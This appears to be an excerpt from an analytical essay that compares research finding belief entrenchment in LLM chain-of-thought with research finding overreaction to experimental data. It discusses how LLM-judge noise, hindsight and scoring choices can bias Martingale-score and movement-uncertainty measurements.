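They tested six models on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket and were about events after the models' training data ended. The value-laden questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. For the third kind, the models read the abstract and reviews of a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference and decided whether to accept it. They ran each model with no system prompt, with one that encouraged critical thinking, and with one that told it to argue only for its existing belief. The table gives the chain-of-thought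 scores without a system prompt.

| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.002 | +0.067 | +0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.021 | +0.050 | +0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.034 | +0.116 | +0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.076 | +0.121 | +0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.035 | +0.142 | +0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.018 | +0.104 | +0.082 |

Across all three prompt conditions, 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought scores were positive, 48 of them significantly. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review. These scores are per reasoning step, so the effect can accumulate. At 0.037 per step, two beliefs that start 0.10 apart would be about 0.14 apart after ten steps.

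He and colleagues conclude that entrenchment is widespread. Telling models to think critically barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 compared with 0.075 without a system prompt. DeepSeek R1 was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the other models. Having two copies of a model debate also reduced entrenchment. In the debates about forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were slightly negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

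All three negative chain-of-thought scores came from paper review with the prompt that told models to argue only for their existing belief, even though that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment. The models may have sounded so certain from the first step that their scores had little room to become more extreme.

A positive slope doesn't always mean that a reasoner moved towards the answer it favoured. If its belief falls from 0.60 to 0.56 on one claim and from 0.80 to 0.78 on another, the slope is +0.10, even though it moved away from the answer it favoured both times. To identify entrenchment, a researcher also needs the intercept $\beta_0$, which helps to show where beliefs rise and where they fall.

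A reasoner may be right to move towards what it already favoured. If it gives a probability of 0.60 to claims that are true 80% of the time, and 0.40 to claims that are true 20% of the time, good reasoning should make its beliefs more extreme. The slope would then be positive because the reasoner started out underconfident.

In chain-of-thought forecasting, higher Martingale Scores went with less accurate forecasts, which is some evidence against this favourable interpretation. If models had good reason to become more confident, the settings with higher scores should have produced better forecasts. He and colleagues compared the size of each setting's score with its Brier score, for which lower is better. A Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 0.5, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score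 above 0.25.

He and colleagues describe the link as causal, but it is a correlation across settings, even after controlling for differences such as the choice of model. They also used the absolute value of the Martingale Score, so settings where models overreacted counted the same as settings where models entrenched their beliefs. They could not demonstrate the link for paper review, which they attribute to the randomness of acceptance decisions. Comparing the accuracy of each reasoner's first and last beliefs would show more directly whether the changes improved them.

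### If the scores are the judge's own opinions

The published prompt asks the judge, GPT-4o, for its own probability after each step. If GPT-4o followed the prompt literally, the regression shows how GPT-4o's opinion changed as it read and may reveal nothing about how the reasoner's belief changed.

Suppose a reasoner assigns probability 0.80 to some claims and 0.20 to others, and these probabilities stay fixed while it writes out its reasons. The judge is a similar model, so it starts with similar but less extreme probabilities, 0.70 and 0.30. Reading the reasons moves these to 0.74 and 0.26. The judge's slope is $0.08/0.40 = +0.20$, while the reasoner's is zero.

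The judge in this example isn't updating rationally either. It should expect a model to argue mostly for what the model already believes, and discount the arguments for that reason. A positive slope would show that the judge failed to do this, but not that reasoning had entrenched the model's belief. That would still be a useful finding about how one-sided reasoning persuades readers, and He and colleagues are partly concerned with misleading users. The link with accuracy would also concern the judge's forecasts instead of the reasoner's.

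A researcher who asked the judge for both numbers at every step could calculate a separate slope for each. If only the slope for the judge's opinion were positive, the entrenchment would be the judge's rather than the reasoner's.

### How noise imitates overreaction

Akke and colleagues identified a problem that arises even when the judge reports the right quantity. If the judge's first reading of a belief is too high by chance, its next reading will probably be lower, so the belief will seem to have fallen even if it never changed.

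To see the size of the effect, write the judge's reading at step $t$ as $b_t = \beta_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $\beta_t$ is the reasoner's credence and $\varepsilon_t$ is an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. The measured change is

$$\Delta b_t = \Delta\beta_t + \varepsilon_{t+1} - \varepsilon_t.$$

The same error $\varepsilon_t$ appears with a plus sign in the earlier reading and a minus sign in the change. This subtracts $\sigma^2$ from their covariance and adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance of the earlier reading. For a rational reasoner, whose true changes are unrelated to its earlier credence, the slope is therefore

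$$M = \frac{-\sigma^2}{\text{Var}(\beta_t)+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose that the reasoner's credences have a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.20) and the judge's errors have a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.10). The slope is then $-0.01/0.05 = -0.20$. A perfectly rational reasoner would seem to overreact strongly, and collecting more traces would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

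Akke and colleagues' remedy is to use the belief before the earlier one as an *instrument*, a variable that is related to the earlier belief but not to the error in reading it. Their corrected slope is

$$\tilde M = \frac{\text{Cov}(b_{t-1},\,\Delta b_t)}{\text{Cov}(b_{t-1},\,b_t)}.$$

The reading $b_{t-1}$ contains the error $\varepsilon_{t-1}$, while the change contains only $\varepsilon_t$ and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$. If the errors are independent, none of them affects either covariance on average, and the slope for a rational reasoner is zero. The method needs three readings in a row, so it doesn't work for the first change in a series.

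They checked it on a simulated agent that had to find a hidden combination of components. After each guess, the agent received a noisy count of how many components matched and updated its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. The researchers then added random errors to the recorded beliefs. Over 300 runs, the uncorrected slope was −0.035, close to the −0.040 that the formula predicts. The corrected slope was +0.002, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

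This check confirms the algebra, but it can't show that a real judge's errors are independent, because the researchers generated the errors in the check to be independent. A judge that misreads a phrase in one trace may misread it again in the next. An error that is the same at every step cancels out of the change and causes little trouble. Errors that persist for a while and then fade are worse. If the variances are the same as before, but errors one step apart correlate at 0.5 and errors two steps apart at 0.25, a rational reasoner would have an uncorrected slope of −0.10 and a corrected slope of about −0.06. The correction would remove less than half of the bias.

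### Movement and uncertainty

Akke and colleagues also used a test from Augenblick and Rabin that compares how much a belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence. Uncertainty at a credence of $c$ is $c(1-c)$, which is highest at 0.50 and zero at 0 or 1. For a rational reasoner, movement and the reduction in uncertainty are equal on average.

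For the load test, a pass moves the credence from 0.80 to 0.94, a squared change of 0.020, and reduces uncertainty by 0.105. A failure moves it to 0.50, a squared change of 0.09, and increases uncertainty by 0.09. Weighted by 0.68 and 0.32, the squared change and the reduction in uncertainty both average 0.042. Someone whose beliefs keep moving without becoming more certain has excess movement, which suggests overreaction or forgetting earlier evidence. When a credence starts at 0.50, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal whatever happens next, so comparing them could never detect an error in the bridge reasoner's change from 0.50 to 0.80.

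Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than expected. Independent errors in the recorded beliefs also add an average of $2\sigma^2$ of movement per step, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole 20%. They add that random fluctuation in a person's actual belief is a departure from rationality and shouldn't be corrected away. When a judge supplies the numbers, some of the fluctuation comes from the judge, so a correction is more clearly needed.

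### Overreaction to experimental results

Akke and colleagues applied both tests to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models worked on seven datasets covering proteins, peptides, chemical reactions, solar-cell materials and catalysts. They chose a batch of experiments in each of ten rounds and saw the results before choosing the next. The analysis of beliefs left out the catalyst dataset because the catalysts were mixtures of metals, and beliefs about the individual metals were hard to attribute.

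The researchers also inferred beliefs from the models' choices. For each feature of an experiment, such as the solvent, they took a weighted average of the share of the batch that used each option and the share it would have if all options were used equally. For example, if three of the five experiments in a batch use the same solvent and there are four to choose from, that solvent's share is 0.60 and its equal share would be 0.25. Weighting these by 5/9 and 4/9 gives a belief of 0.44.

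Across 13,484 traces, the beliefs the judge read from the text correlated at 0.76 with those inferred from choices, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The judge could see the final choices, so some of this agreement may have come from reading the choices instead of the reasoning. Akke and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the judge was not just copying, since it often favoured options the model didn't choose. In one case, a model wrote that it should probably choose a concentration of 0.1 or 0.153. The judge gave 0.153 a probability of 0.45, although the model did not use it in that batch.

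The reply shows that the judge also used the reasoning, but it doesn't show how high the correlation would be without the choices. The researchers could find out by deleting the choices from the traces and running the judge again.

Both tests indicated overreaction at every step, whether or not the prompt named the chemicals. The slope was negative and movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty, even after correction for noise. Beliefs inferred from choices gave the same result. Beliefs changed about three times as much after the first set of experimental results as after later sets.

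This is stronger evidence than a single uncorrected slope, but there are other possible explanations. One is that the judge exaggerated the models' confidence, which Akke and colleagues could not rule out. Suppose a judge doubles the log-odds of every credence, so that it reads 0.80 as 0.94, 0.94 as 0.996 and 0.50 as 0.50. It attributes a credence of 0.94 to the bridge reasoner before the load test, and an average of $0.68\times0.996 + 0.32\times0.50 = 0.84$ afterwards. The reasoner is rational but seems to overreact, and the correction doesn't help because the judge's error isn't random noise. The models' choices are a useful check because they don't come from the judge.

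But the models may instead have been experimenting, which their choices do not rule out. They mentioned exploration in 92% of traces. A chemist may argue for trying an unfamiliar solvent to learn about it, without believing it is the best one, and then drop it once the results are in. The judge's reading of the chemist's belief and the solvent's share of the batch would both rise and then fall, even if the belief hardly changed. If the chemist tests the solvent for two rounds, the errors in consecutive readings are linked, but the correction assumes they are not.

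A third possibility is that the models were too sure of their first guesses, in which case correct updating would also make them less sure.

Akke and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from averages when they say that their results rule out entrenchment. One of their cases looks like attachment to prior knowledge. In that task, the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) was obscure. GPT-5.4 chose it in 5.6% of its selections when the prompt named the chemicals, and in 48.5% when unrelated words replaced the names. With the real names, it chose a much better-known ligand in 63.3% of its selections. A model can overreact to the results it sees and still hold on to a belief by rarely running the experiment that would challenge it.

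### Why the two studies may disagree

The studies differ in several ways that could affect the sign of the slope.

| | He and colleagues | Akke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What happens between readings | The model writes another step | New experimental results arrive |
| What the prompt asks the judge for | Its own probability | The reasoner's probability |
| What the judge sees | All the steps at once | The full trace of one round, including the choices |
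| Correction for noise | No | Yes |
| Slope | Positive in 51 of 54 chain-of-thought settings | Negative at every step |

Noise alone can't explain the disagreement. Independent errors lower the measured slope, so correcting for them would make He and colleagues' positive scores larger. With the invented variances used earlier, a measured slope of +0.037 would mean a true slope of about +0.30. The actual correction might be much smaller, because their judge scored all the steps in a single reply and probably made similar errors at neighbouring steps.

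The arrival of new data is a more promising explanation. The models studied by He and colleagues received nothing new while they reasoned, whereas those studied by Akke and colleagues received fresh results every round. Without new data, a model might build a case for its first impression, then give too much weight to the next result it sees. Akke and colleagues propose a similar explanation, noting that earlier studies found entrenchment when models had rich prior knowledge and no data, and overreaction when they had weak data and no useful prior knowledge. Their own tasks combined rich prior knowledge with a little data, and the models mostly overreacted.

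Other experiments without a judge support the idea that models overreact to data. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), Qwen3-32B repeatedly forecast the next value in a random series. When it raised its forecast after seeing a new value, the forecast tended to be too high. The overreaction was strongest in series where each shock faded quickly and weakest in random walks, where shocks last. An earlier experiment with people found the same pattern.

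The same model can show both tendencies. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Choosing an answer made the models more confident in it and less likely to change it. But they also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted their answer than to advice that agreed with it. The setting studied by He and colleagues resembles the first situation, since the model builds on its own earlier statements. A surprising experimental result is more like contradictory advice.

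Both studies may well be right, therefore, about the models they tested. But their judges also estimated different quantities, so we can't yet attribute the contrast between entrenchment and overreaction to new data alone. Applying one judge prompt and one noise correction to both sets of traces would remove two of the differences. Akke and colleagues have published their traces, so their half of this comparison would be easy.

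### When the judge has seen the ending

A judge that reads a whole trace before scoring its early steps can make a rational reasoner look entrenched.

Suppose the final belief counts for 20% of the judge's early score and the true early belief for the other 80%. Let $\beta_0$ be the reasoner's early credence and $D$ its true change, which is unrelated to $\beta_0$ because the reasoner is rational. The early score is $\beta_0 + 0.2D$. If the final score is correct, the measured change is $0.8D$. Both now contain $D$ with a plus sign, so they rise and fall together. With a variance of 0.04 for the early credence and 0.02 for the change, the slope is

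$$M = \frac{0.8\times0.2\times0.02}{0.04 + 0.2^2\times0.02} = \frac{0.0032}{0.0408} \approx +0.08.$$

This figure is close to some of He and colleagues' scores but doesn't explain them, because it covers the change over a whole trace and their scores are per step. If the same total change came in ten equal and independent steps, and the final belief again counted for 20% of each earlier score, the slope at the first step would be only about +0.008, well below their averages of 0.037 to 0.103. But the true variances and the amount of influence are unknown, so the possibility needs a test.

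To test whether later steps influence the scores of early ones, a researcher can have the judge score the same traces twice, once with all the steps visible and once with the steps revealed one at a time, using a new conversation for each reading. If they do, the slope should fall when the judge can't see the later steps.

Noise complicates the comparison, because separate readings probably have more independent errors, which also lower the slope. A researcher might therefore attribute a drop to the hidden ending when noise caused it. One solution is to collect two separate readings at every point, calculate the change from one set, and use the other as the instrument for the earlier belief, so that chance errors no longer link the change to the instrument. Unlike Akke and colleagues' correction, this also works for the first change in a trace. It doesn't remove errors that both readings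 share, such as a habit of exaggerating confidence.

To detect shared errors, the researcher can ask the reasoner for its probability at the same points, in separate copies of the conversation. The slope of these stated probabilities needs the same correction for noise, since a model's answers vary between requests. If the judge's readings show entrenchment but the reasoner's stated probabilities do not, the judge probably introduced the apparent entrenchment.
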